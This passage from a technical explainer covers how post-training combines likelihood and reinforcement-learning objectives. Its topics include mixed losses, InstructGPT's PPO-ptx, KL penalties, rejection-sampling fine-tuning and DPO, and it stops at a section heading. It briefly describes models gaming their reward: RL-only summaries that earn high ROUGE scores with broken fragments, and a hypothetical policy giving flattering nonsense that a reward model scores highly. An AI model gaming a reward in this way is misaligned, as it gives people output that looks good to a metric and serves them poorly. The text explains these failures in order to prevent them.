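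Google also had people rate 500 French translations from 0 to 6. The translations came from ensembles of eight models, and refinement had raised their BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16. The average rating was 4.46 before refinement and 4.44 after. Google suggested that the sample was too small, the BLEU gain was too slight for people to notice, or BLEU doesn't match what readers value. It then left RL out of its experiments on production data. Google compared the mixture with likelihood training but not with RL alone, so its results can't show what the likelihood term contributed. Two years later, *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) still described the likelihood term's stabilising effect as an assumption.

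Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) compared the mixed loss with RL alone in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They trained a model to summarise news articles by maximum likelihood, then continued with either RL alone or a mixture of RL and maximum likelihood, using ROUGE-L as the reward. For 100 test articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

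| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| RL only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

RL alone gave the best automatic scores and by far the least readable summaries. One of them, about a Formula 1 race, ended with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the mixture's coherent summary of the same article scored 44.00. The fragments presumably matched words in the reference, and ROUGE does not penalize bad grammar. The mixture's gain was 45% smaller than RL's on ROUGE-1 and 61% smaller on ROUGE-L, but people rated its summaries above those of both other models.

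The mixed loss was $\gamma\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma)\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML}}$ with $\gamma = 0.9984$, which gives the likelihood term a weight of 0.0016. Paulus and colleagues explain that $\gamma$ corrects for the different magnitudes of the two losses, so the small weight does not mean a small influence. Their loss had no KL penalty, and only the likelihood term favoured well-formed English. That term was computed on reference summaries, which are good answers to the same task that the RL term was training. InstructGPT's loss has a KL penalty to discourage degenerate text, and its likelihood term is computed on text unrelated to the RL prompts.

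### The PPO-ptx objective

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT from GPT-3, its 2020 pretrained model, at 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for SFT and ranked sets of four to nine sampled answers. OpenAI trained a 6B reward model on the rankings, then ran PPO on about 31,000 customer prompts.

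In its first RL runs, OpenAI noticed that the models were getting worse at public benchmarks such as SQuADv2 and DROP, both of which test reading comprehension. The team called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that it would give people a reason to prefer models that were more capable but unaligned. To reduce it, they added a term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{RL}},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(z)\right]$$

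The first expectation is the reward with its KL penalty, where the policy writes the answer $y$ to a customer's prompt $x$. In the second, $z$ is text drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data, with no prompt and no reward. OpenAI set $\beta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 27.8$ and called the method PPO-ptx. The name InstructGPT normally refers to models trained this way. OpenAI also trained models with $\gamma = 0$, which it called PPO. These are pure RLHF, so the paper compares the two approaches with the same reward model.

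In each iteration, the policy answers 512 prompts and the reward model scores each answer. The program randomly splits the answers into eight minibatches of 64 and goes through them once. For each minibatch, it computes the PPO gradient and the gradient of the log-probability of some pretraining text, multiplies the second by 27.8, and adds the two before changing the parameters. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every RL answer, or 512 per minibatch. Over the full run of 256,000 answers, the policy trained on about two million pieces of pretraining text. PPO's limit on how far a batch can move the policy applies only to the RL part.

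Raising $\gamma$ gives the pretraining text more weight, whereas using more pretraining examples per answer at the same $\gamma$ only makes the gradient less noisy. The number of examples still mattered. With four per answer, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training, which the term is meant to prevent. Preliminary runs with 32 got better human ratings but took several times as long. Eight was a compromise that doubled the training time compared with plain PPO. The extra time was acceptable because the whole PPO-ptx run for the 175B model took about 1.6% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

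The right coefficient depends on the scale of the reward and on whether a program sums or averages the loss over tokens, so 27.8 is of little use outside this setup. Google's coefficient, for example, was 0.017. Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of values on the 1.3B model and found that $\gamma$ had to be at least 20 to recover the lost performance. Higher values lowered the reward on held-out prompts, though human ratings hardly changed. 27.8 worked well at all three model sizes.

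OpenAI also mixed 10% pretraining data into the SFT stage that RL started from. This seemed to help slightly, but the final models were not very sensitive to it.

### What the term changed

Labelers who compared answers to customers' prompts had no strong preference between PPO and PPO-ptx, though the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on prompts written for the original GPT-3 models. Labelers preferred both methods to GPT-3 by a wide margin. They chose the 175B PPO-ptx model's answers over GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was prompted with examples to help it follow instructions.

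The difference on the benchmarks was large. The following scores are for the 175B models, with a few worked examples in each prompt. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description, and in QuAC, it answers questions in a conversation about a passage.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
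| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC (F1) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Plain PPO scored a third lower than GPT-3 on translation and a quarter lower on SQuADv2. PPO-ptx recovered about three quarters of the decline on translation and DROP and all of it on SQuADv2, and it scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Of these benchmarks, HellaSwag is the closest to what likelihood training optimises, because the model's answer is the continuation to which it assigns the highest probability, computed token by token.

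Ouyang and colleagues report that PPO-ptx still lagged behind GPT-3 on SQuADv2, DROP and translation. For the largest model, the lag on SQuADv2 appears only when the prompt contains no worked examples, where PPO-ptx scored 59.9 and GPT-3 64.3. The clearest failure is on DROP without examples, where GPT-3 scored 27.5, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2, so the pretraining term recovered only about 15% of the points PPO lost. The SFT model had scored 15.8, which suggests that most of the damage on this task comes from fine-tuning on demonstrations, before RL begins.

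The term also slowed the decline without stopping it. When OpenAI trained the 1.3B model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

Some evidence also supports the old assumption that likelihood training stabilises RL. In tests on the 1.3B and 6B models, every plain PPO run with a learning rate (the size of each step) above about $8\times10^{-6}$ diverged, while PPO-ptx was less sensitive to the learning rate.

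The term restored some of GPT-3's faults along with its skills. TruthfulQA consists of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. At 1.3B parameters, 31% of GPT-3's answers were true, compared with 55% for PPO and 30% for PPO-ptx. At 175B, the drop from PPO to PPO-ptx was much smaller, from 76% to 71%, but it grew to 94% to 61% when the prompt included an instruction to answer only when certain. This is probably because web pages repeat the same misconceptions and the likelihood term raises the probability of the pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues suggest filtering the pretraining text used in the mix as one way to reduce harmful outputs.

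A test for social bias shows most clearly where the term acts. The CrowS-Pairs dataset contains pairs of sentences that differ only in the person or group they describe, and the score measures how evenly a model divides its probability between the two, with 1 for an even split. When the sentences appeared with no instruction, the 175B GPT-3 scored 0.410, PPO 0.326 and PPO-ptx 0.413. The two smaller PPO-ptx models also came within 0.004 of the GPT-3 models of the same size. When OpenAI put an instruction to be respectful before each sentence, GPT-3 scored 0.362, PPO 0.270 and PPO-ptx 0.243. PPO-ptx therefore behaved almost exactly like GPT-3 on bare text like that found on web pages, but more like PPO on text that began with an instruction.

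This may also explain how the benchmarks could recover with so little drop in human preference. A customer's request and an ordinary web page are mostly different contexts, and a large model can learn to respond differently to each. The two parts of the loss conflict only where the contexts are similar or where the model has to use the same parameters for both. TruthfulQA's plain question-and-answer format is probably one such overlap.

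### Why a larger KL penalty did not do the same job

The obvious alternative to a pretraining term was to strengthen the term PPO already had for keeping the policy close to an earlier model. OpenAI tried this on the 1.3B model, turning the pretraining term off ($\gamma = 0$) and raising the existing term's coefficient $\beta$ as high as 2.0, a hundred times the default. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover at any value tested, and the reward on held-out prompts dropped significantly.

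The two terms probably have different effects because they are computed on different text. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model on the policy's own answers to the RL prompts, while the likelihood term is computed on outside documents, regardless of what the policy would have written. The choice of reference model seems a less likely explanation. Staying close to an SFT model that has already lost a skill can't bring the skill back, but OpenAI got similar results when it used the original GPT-3 as the reference.

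Suppose that every RL prompt is in English. After some training, the policy gives each answer to these prompts the same probability as the reference model does, but it has lost its ability to use French. This is possible because a model uses many of the same parameters for both languages, so an update that leaves English intact can still damage French. The KL penalty is the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over English answers. Every one of those differences is zero, so the penalty stays at zero even if $\beta$ is raised from 0.02 to 2.0.

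Suppose that 2% of the tokens in the pretraining text are French, and that the probability the policy gives to the correct next French token has fallen from 0.2 to 0.02. The loss on each of those tokens has risen by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, which raises the average loss over all the pretraining text by 0.046. With $\gamma = 27.8$ and a loss averaged over tokens, the objective falls by about 1.3. This is a large drop, because a one-point advantage in the reward model means that people prefer an answer 73% of the time. The resulting gradient directly raises the probability of the French tokens.

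In a real run the policy also changes on the RL prompts, so the KL is not zero. A larger $\beta$ then protects French a little, because a policy that changes less in English will usually do less damage elsewhere. But this protection is indirect, and it lowers reward on every prompt. That fits OpenAI's results, in which the benchmarks partially recovered and reward dropped a lot. The example is close to InstructGPT's actual situation, since its training data was over 96% English and French translation was one of the skills it lost.

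The reverse can also happen, so PPO-ptx needs the KL penalty as well. A policy could predict web pages as well as GPT-3 does but answer customers with flattering nonsense that the reward model scores highly. Its likelihood loss on pretraining text would be unchanged, but its KL from the reference would be large. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gives two purposes for the penalty: to keep the policy's answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained, which addresses this case, and to keep the policy from settling too early on one kind of answer. Consistent with this, human ratings in OpenAI's experiments were poor at $\beta = 0$ and at $\beta = 2$ even with the likelihood term, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

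The likelihood term differs from the KL penalty both in the text it uses and in the direction of the divergence (forward instead of reverse KL). OpenAI's comparison changed both at once, so it doesn't show which matters more. The French example suggests that the text does, because an ordinary KL penalty would also detect the loss of French ability if it were computed on the policy's continuations of French documents. Ouyang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, calling the pretraining data distribution "critical" for fixing the regressions.

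### After InstructGPT

Alibaba used the same kind of term, which it called a pretrained gradient, when it trained its Qwen chat models with PPO in 2023. Like OpenAI, it found that the term needed much more pretraining data than PPO data. Too large a coefficient considerably weakened the policy's alignment to the reward model, while too small a coefficient did little to reduce the alignment tax. OpenAI had also found that too large a coefficient lowered its reward scores, though not its human ratings.

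Unlike OpenAI, Alibaba found that with its reward model and a KL coefficient of 0.04, the KL penalty alone was enough to prevent losses on benchmarks outside code and mathematics, including tests of common sense and reading comprehension. A penalty fifty times stronger had not prevented OpenAI's losses on reading comprehension. Alibaba gave no figures and limited its claim to one reward model, so this is weaker evidence than OpenAI's sweep. Still, it suggests that RLHF doesn't always cause losses like InstructGPT's. How much a model loses, and so how much it needs the pretraining term, probably depends on what its SFT data and RL prompts cover and on how much optimizing the reward changes it.

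A likelihood term can also go into the reward model's loss instead of the policy's. Zheng and colleagues trained a reward model both to score the preferred answer above the rejected one and to predict the preferred answer's text. The likelihood term can affect the policy only by changing the reward model's scores. It never contributes a gradient to the policy, so it does not make the RL stage a hybrid.

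*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) finds that old data has different effects in SFT and KL-regularised RL, using a simplified model that divides its probability between an old behaviour and a new one. If SFT uses only new data, the optimum gives the old behaviour zero probability. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the data is old, the optimum gives it a probability of exactly $\lambda$. In KL-regularised RL, replaying old samples does not move the optimum if they are reweighted to correct for the extra sampling. Replay still helps because, without it, a small batch may contain no old samples by chance, and its update then resembles training on new data alone.

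Like the SFT case, PPO-ptx adds a separate objective with its own weight, rather than reweighting the pretraining text to leave the RL objective unchanged. It therefore changes which policy is best. The French example needs this separate objective because French does not appear in the RL objective, so sampling more carefully from that objective would not protect it.

The same reasoning applies to recent recipes that train on verifiable rewards without a KL penalty. The penalty protects skills outside the RL prompts only indirectly, by limiting how much the model changes, so dropping it removes only that indirect protection. If the loss has no likelihood term either, a developer who wants to keep those skills has to include prompts that exercise them or keep the updates small enough that little else changes.

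## Likelihood training on samples chosen by a reward

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the reward only to select answers for likelihood training, so it has no RL loss, unlike PPO-ptx, which adds a likelihood term to one. Meta used the method for every version of Llama 2-Chat, and DeepSeek used it between RL stages for its reasoning model R1. It is the hardest method to classify as either likelihood training or RL, because under some conditions its gradient is exactly an RL gradient.

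### The sampling loop

One round of RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), as Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) describe it in *RAFT*, has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample $K$ answers to each from the current model.
2. Score every answer with the reward model.
3. Keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and discard the rest.
4. Train the current model on the kept answers by maximum likelihood, then go back to step 1 with the new model.

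The loop runs until the average reward stops rising. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying every reward by ten does not affect the training. A developer can add a KL penalty by subtracting it from each score before ranking the samples.

Dong and colleagues compared RAFT with PPO on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, starting both from the same SFT model. They measured the average reward on held-out prompts and the perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts people's preferred answers better.

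| Training | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.772 | 3.781 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 |
| RAFT, $K=8$ | 2.143 | 3.921 |
| RAFT, $K=32$ | 2.294 | 4.031 |

With 32 samples per prompt, RAFT reached a higher reward than either PPO run and damaged the model's predictions less. People who compared answers to 100 prompts preferred RAFT's to the first PPO model's by 66 to 14 and to the second's by 44 to 32, with ties on the rest. But the comparison was uneven, because RAFT adjusted every parameter, while Dong and colleagues trained PPO with LoRA, which adjusts only small added matrices. They used LoRA because PPO needed four models in memory at once. RAFT can load one model at a time, since sampling, scoring and training are separate jobs.

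That separation also lets one model learn from another's answers. GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is smaller and weaker than LLaMA-7B, started at a reward of −1.23. RAFT raised this to 0.21 using the model's own samples and to 0.74 using samples from LLaMA-7B. A weak model can therefore gain more from a stronger model's answers than from on-policy data, which is consistent with Meta's decision to train the smaller Llama 2 models on the 70B model's answers.

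Related methods differ mainly in where each round starts and how it uses the scores. STaR (2022) generates one answer per problem, trains on the correct ones, and restarts from the original pretrained model every round (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*). *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) describes two other methods. In ReST, the current policy generates a batch of answers, offline RL (RL on a fixed batch) trains the policy on them, and the cycle repeats. ReST-EM repeats a simpler loop a few times, sampling answers, keeping those that pass a check, and fine-tuning on them.

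"EM" stands for expectation–maximisation, a statistical method for fitting models with hidden variables. Here the hidden variable is the reasoning that leads to a known correct answer. Sampling from the model and discarding samples with wrong answers gives reasoning from the model's distribution conditional on a correct answer, and likelihood training then fits the model to that reasoning.

### When the gradient is a policy gradient

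Suppose the reward is 1 for an answer that passes a check and 0 for one that fails, and let $p$ be the current model's pass rate on a prompt. The policy gradient for that prompt is

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right] = p\;\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\;\middle|\;r(y)=1\right]$$

Failing answers contribute nothing to the first expectation because their reward is zero. The second expectation is the likelihood gradient on passing answers, so for each prompt the two methods move the parameters in the same direction. If the program keeps every passing answer and divides by the total number of answers it sampled, the two updates are identical. The method is then a policy gradient without negative examples, because passing answers have weight one and failing answers have weight zero.

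Subtracting a baseline would give the failing answers negative weights but would not change the expected gradient, so with unlimited fresh samples, negative examples would not affect the update. Any effect they have in practice comes from small or stale samples, or from the extra rescaling in algorithms such as GRPO.

The number of answers kept per prompt affects how much each prompt counts in training. If one prompt has a pass rate of 0.9 and another has 0.1, a program that keeps every passing answer will collect nine times as many from the easy prompt. If it instead samples four answers per prompt and keeps at most one passing answer, it gets an answer from the easy prompt almost always and from the hard prompt 34% of the time, so the ratio falls to about three. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) identifies this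 bias towards easy prompts as a weakness of giving every prompt the same number of samples.

The match with RL also requires fresh samples. After the first step on a batch, an exact policy gradient would weight each passing answer by PPO's ratio, $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, whereas likelihood training keeps its weight at one. On a fixed batch, likelihood training therefore converges to the old policy with the failing answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) likewise argues that training without negative examples keeps the policy near the model that generated the samples, and that further progress requires new ones.

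Xiong and colleagues tested a correction, RAFT++, which adds the missing ratio and PPO's clipping. On a 7B Qwen model trained for mathematics, it raised the average score on three benchmarks from 52.3% to 56.1%. Adding the ratio without clipping gave worse results than plain RAFT. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a few very large ratios made the updates unstable, since an answer whose probability has already risen gets a larger weight, which raises its probability further.

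### How far best-of-n selection moves from the sampling model

Best-of-$n$ selection means sampling $n$ answers from a reference model and keeping the one with the highest reward. The usual formula for its distance from the reference model is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

where $\pi^{(n)}$ is the distribution of the selected answer. This gives 1.40 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) at $n=10$ and 3.62 at $n=100$. To derive it, let $u$ be the share of the reference model's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and for the best of $n$ its density is $n u^{n-1}$. The KL is the average logarithm of that density, $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$.

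The derivation treats the scores as continuous, so no two samples are the same or tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) that in general the formula is only an upper bound. If no single answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula exceeds the true KL by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. At $n=10$, this error is below 0.01 when every answer has a probability under about 1 in 18,000, which is usually true of long answers. But when the reference model has only two equally likely answers, the true KL never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, however large $n$ becomes.

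The three answers from the first section, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, lie between these extremes. Best-of-10 selects them with probabilities of 0.006, 0.343 and 0.651. The true KL is then 1.24, while the formula gives 1.40. At $n=100$ the true KL is 2.30 and the formula gives 3.62.

Ties in the reward have a similar effect, even when every answer is long and unique. With a pass-or-fail reward and a random choice among the passing answers, selection can only shift probability from failing answers to passing ones. The KL then stays below $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the prompt's pass rate. For a pass rate of one half, this bound is 0.69. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide for reward models with finely graded scores, but a poor one for verifiable rewards.

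It also describes the selected answers, and the model trained on them may not move as far. If training reproduced the selected distribution perfectly, two rounds of best-of-10 would equal one round of best-of-100, because the best of ten answers, each already the best of ten, is the best of a hundred. The two rounds would need only 20 samples per prompt instead of 100, which is a good reason to repeat the loop instead of raising $n$. In one set of RAFT runs, going from 8 samples to 32 raised the reward only from 2.18 to 2.33.

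Best-of-$n$ distillation methods such as BOND train the model to match $\pi^{(n)}$ itself, so that one sample from the trained model is as good as the best of $n$ from the old one. Beirami and colleagues give the target's exact form when no two answers tie: $\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$, where $F(y)$ is the probability that a reference answer scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. They note that distillation methods also use this formula with non-integer $n$. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has the same target but uses less information, since it trains only on the winning answers.

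### Curated data as reinforcement learning

A reward can also weight answers instead of accepting or rejecting them. Reward-weighted likelihood multiplies each answer's log-probability by its reward, so an answer with a reward of 2 counts twice as much as one with a reward of 1. In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) use this loss to argue that ordinary SFT on selected examples is a form of RL.

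Their argument starts from the expected reward, rewritten as an average over answers from the reference model that wrote the data. For any positive $x$, $x \ge 1+\log x$, and putting the probability ratio in place of $x$ gives

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,r(y)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[r(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\right] + \text{constant}$$

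The right-hand side is reward-weighted likelihood. If the reward is 1 for examples the curator accepted and 0 for the others, it becomes ordinary SFT on the accepted examples. SFT therefore maximises a lower bound on an RL objective, with the curator's approval as the reward. The two sides are equal when the policy equals the reference model, so any change to the policy that raises the bound from there also raises the expected reward. The bound becomes looser as the policy moves away from the reference model.

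Qin and Springenberg show the harm this looseness can do with a choice between two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the left gives 1 half the time. A reference policy pulls each equally often. Two thirds of its successful pulls are of the right lever, so SFT on the successes produces a policy that pulls right two thirds of the time and averages a reward of 5/6. The best policy always pulls right and gets 1, but its lower bound is minus infinity because it gives zero probability to the successful left pulls in the data. In a language model, the left lever corresponds to poor answers that a noisy judge accepts half the time.

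Their remedy, importance-weighted SFT, weights each accepted example by $q/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $q$ is a slightly older copy of the policy. In the example, this shifts more and more weight to the right lever until the policy always pulls it. Repeated rounds of drawing fresh samples, filtering them and fitting the policy exactly would have a similar effect, raising the share of right pulls from 2/3 to 4/5 to 8/9. The weights can become extreme over thousands of tokens, so Qin and Springenberg clip and smooth them.

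Qin and Springenberg tested importance-weighted SFT by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning traces. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model scored 66.7%, compared with 56.7% for an earlier model trained by plain SFT on the same data. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference is three problems. Xiong and colleagues left this benchmark out of their study because its results were so noisy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the score rose from 60.6% to 64.1%, and on MATH 500 it hardly changed. Another model had written the traces, and Qin and Springenberg could not compute its probabilities, so they used the starting model as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The weights in the experiment are therefore only loosely related to those in the derivation. A later paper, *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), reports that its own method outperformed importance-weighted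 SFT in a test of several fine-tuning methods.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) raises the more basic objection that this line of work does not establish an exact equivalence between the SFT gradient and an offline policy gradient. This is a fair objection to the title that claims SFT "is" reinforcement learning. The bound does explain why training on selected examples tends to improve on the model that generated them, but two objectives that agree only at the starting point can have quite different optima, as the levers show.

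### Scoring the pretraining text

The same idea can apply during pretraining. Pretraining normally teaches a model to imitate everything in its text, including falsehoods, insults, private information and bad code, and developers then try to train these habits out. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) instead used a reward model to score the pretraining text and compared several ways of using the scores.

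Filtering removes low-scoring text, much as rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards low-scoring answers. Unlikelihood training keeps the bad text but trains the model to give it lower probability. Conditional training keeps all the text, labels it as good or bad, and trains the model by maximum likelihood to predict the text given its label. When the model is used, the developer supplies the "good" label. The model still learns things from the bad text, such as the facts it contains and what marks it as bad, without learning to write such text by default.

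Conditional training did best overall of the five objectives compared. It reduced undesirable text by up to a factor of ten, both without a prompt and with prompts designed to provoke such text, while performing about as well on other tasks as standard pretraining. It also satisfied the preferences much better than standard pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), lists two exceptions: unlikelihood training was better at resisting attempts to provoke toxic text, and filtering scored higher on HumanEval, a programming test.

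The thesis argues that scoring an entire pretraining corpus with a reward model takes little computation compared with pretraining itself. A rough calculation supports this. Scoring a token takes a forward pass, which is about a third of the computation of training on it with a model of the same size, so a scorer one tenth as large as the language model would add about 3%. The thesis also cites later work that got good results on toxicity by labelling only a fraction of the text. A harder problem may be that developers have to choose the preferences before pretraining, the stage that takes the most computation. The published Llama 2 and Gemini recipes train on preferences after pretraining, so a developer can revise the preferences without repeating pretraining.

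### What is lost without negative examples

Unlike conditional training, which makes some use of bad text, rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards failed samples. Xiong and colleagues measured how much this hurts performance on mathematics problems. They drew from about 860,000 prompts, sampled four answers to each prompt, and collected new samples at every iteration. The scores are averages over the three benchmarks, in per cent.

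| Method | Uses wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Plain policy gradient | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models and beat PPO and the plain policy gradient. Training on wrong answers can even do harm. The plain policy gradient here gives every wrong answer a reward of −1 with no baseline, and dropping the prompts on which all four answers were wrong improved it more than any other single change. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO outperforms the plain method mainly because it ignores such prompts. But subtracting the group's mean reward also reduces the weights on those prompts to zero, and that change alone did not raise the reward, which is hard to reconcile with their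 conclusion.

Leaving out wrong answers hurt RAFT++ later in training. It learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed and fell behind. By then its entropy, the variety in its answers, had dropped sharply, and a model that keeps writing the same solutions rarely finds better ones. The drop may come from how the methods treat prompts the model usually answers correctly. If a prompt has a 90% pass rate, all four sampled answers will be correct about 66% of the time. GRPO then makes no change, because every answer's reward equals the group's average. RAFT still raises the probability of the four sampled answers, which takes probability from correct answers it didn't sample. Over many batches, chance alone can eliminate most of the alternatives. Loosening the clipping limit on probability increases also kept the entropy steadier and improved RAFT++'s later results, so negative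 examples are not the only protection against this loss of variety.

Chaudhry found a much larger gap with little data. He trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a synthetic task in which the model filters and transforms a range of integers, then outputs a single number such as their sum. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning drew all its answers from the base model before training, while GRPO sampled from the current policy at each of 300 steps. Both methods used the same prompts and checker, but Chaudhry tuned the settings only for rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

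| Training prompts | Fine-tuning on correct answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9 | 74.3 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 |
| The 73 mixed prompts the base model sometimes solved | 66.9 | 77.8 |

The base model scored 67.3%, so fine-tuning on its own correct answers barely helped. Most of GRPO's improvement came on hard problems, which had supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers in the mixed set. Three rounds of fine-tuning with new samples each round reached 70.1% on the 73 prompts, closing about 30% of the gap. That 3.2-point gain is not much larger than the 2.3-point differences Chaudhry saw when he evaluated the same model on different machines. Negative examples cannot explain all of the remaining gap, because GRPO also refreshed its samples a hundred times as often and used a higher learning rate. These results and those of Xiong and colleagues suggest that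 stale samples hurt performance more than missing negatives do, but neither study varied the two separately on the same task.

To isolate the effect of wrong answers, Zhu and colleagues (2025), whose results Chaudhry summarises, split the RL update into a part that raises the probability of correct answers and a part that lowers the probability of wrong ones. Training with only the first part improved the success rate of a single attempt but reduced the chance of at least one success in many attempts. Training with only the second part often matched GRPO. When an update makes a wrong answer less likely, the lost probability moves to all the other answers, including correct ones that were not in the batch.

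## Preference losses with a likelihood term

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards the worse answers, whereas direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on both answers in a comparison. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and needs no separate reward model or sampling during training. In practice, DPO often makes the preferred answer less probable too, and several developers have added a likelihood term to prevent this.

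### From the KL-penalised optimum to DPO

The optimum of the KL-penalised objective gives each answer its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by a constant $Z$ for the prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve that formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so $Z$ cancels. With the trained policy in place of $\pi^*$, what remains is the policy's implicit reward, $\hat{r}_\theta = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Putting it into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy:

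$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

For each pair, a program needs four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two answers under the policy and under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has a counterpart written this way that predicts the same preferences and has the same optimal policy.

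The gradient for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right]$$

The factor in front is largest when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly, and it shrinks as the margin between the answers grows.

Rafailov and colleagues call DPO "RL-free", which is accurate for the training procedure, since it uses a fixed set of preference pairs and never scores newly sampled answers. The loss is a maximum-likelihood loss, but its data are the annotators' choices, so minimising it need not make any text more probable. DPO and penalised RL have the same optimum if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and there are enough comparisons, covering every answer the reference model could give. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the two methods can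 produce different policies.

DPO is closer to RL when the rejected answers are fresh samples from the policy. For this case, *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) splits the DPO gradient into weighted SFT on the preferred answers and a policy gradient that gives every sampled answer a negative reward.

### Why preferred answers become less probable

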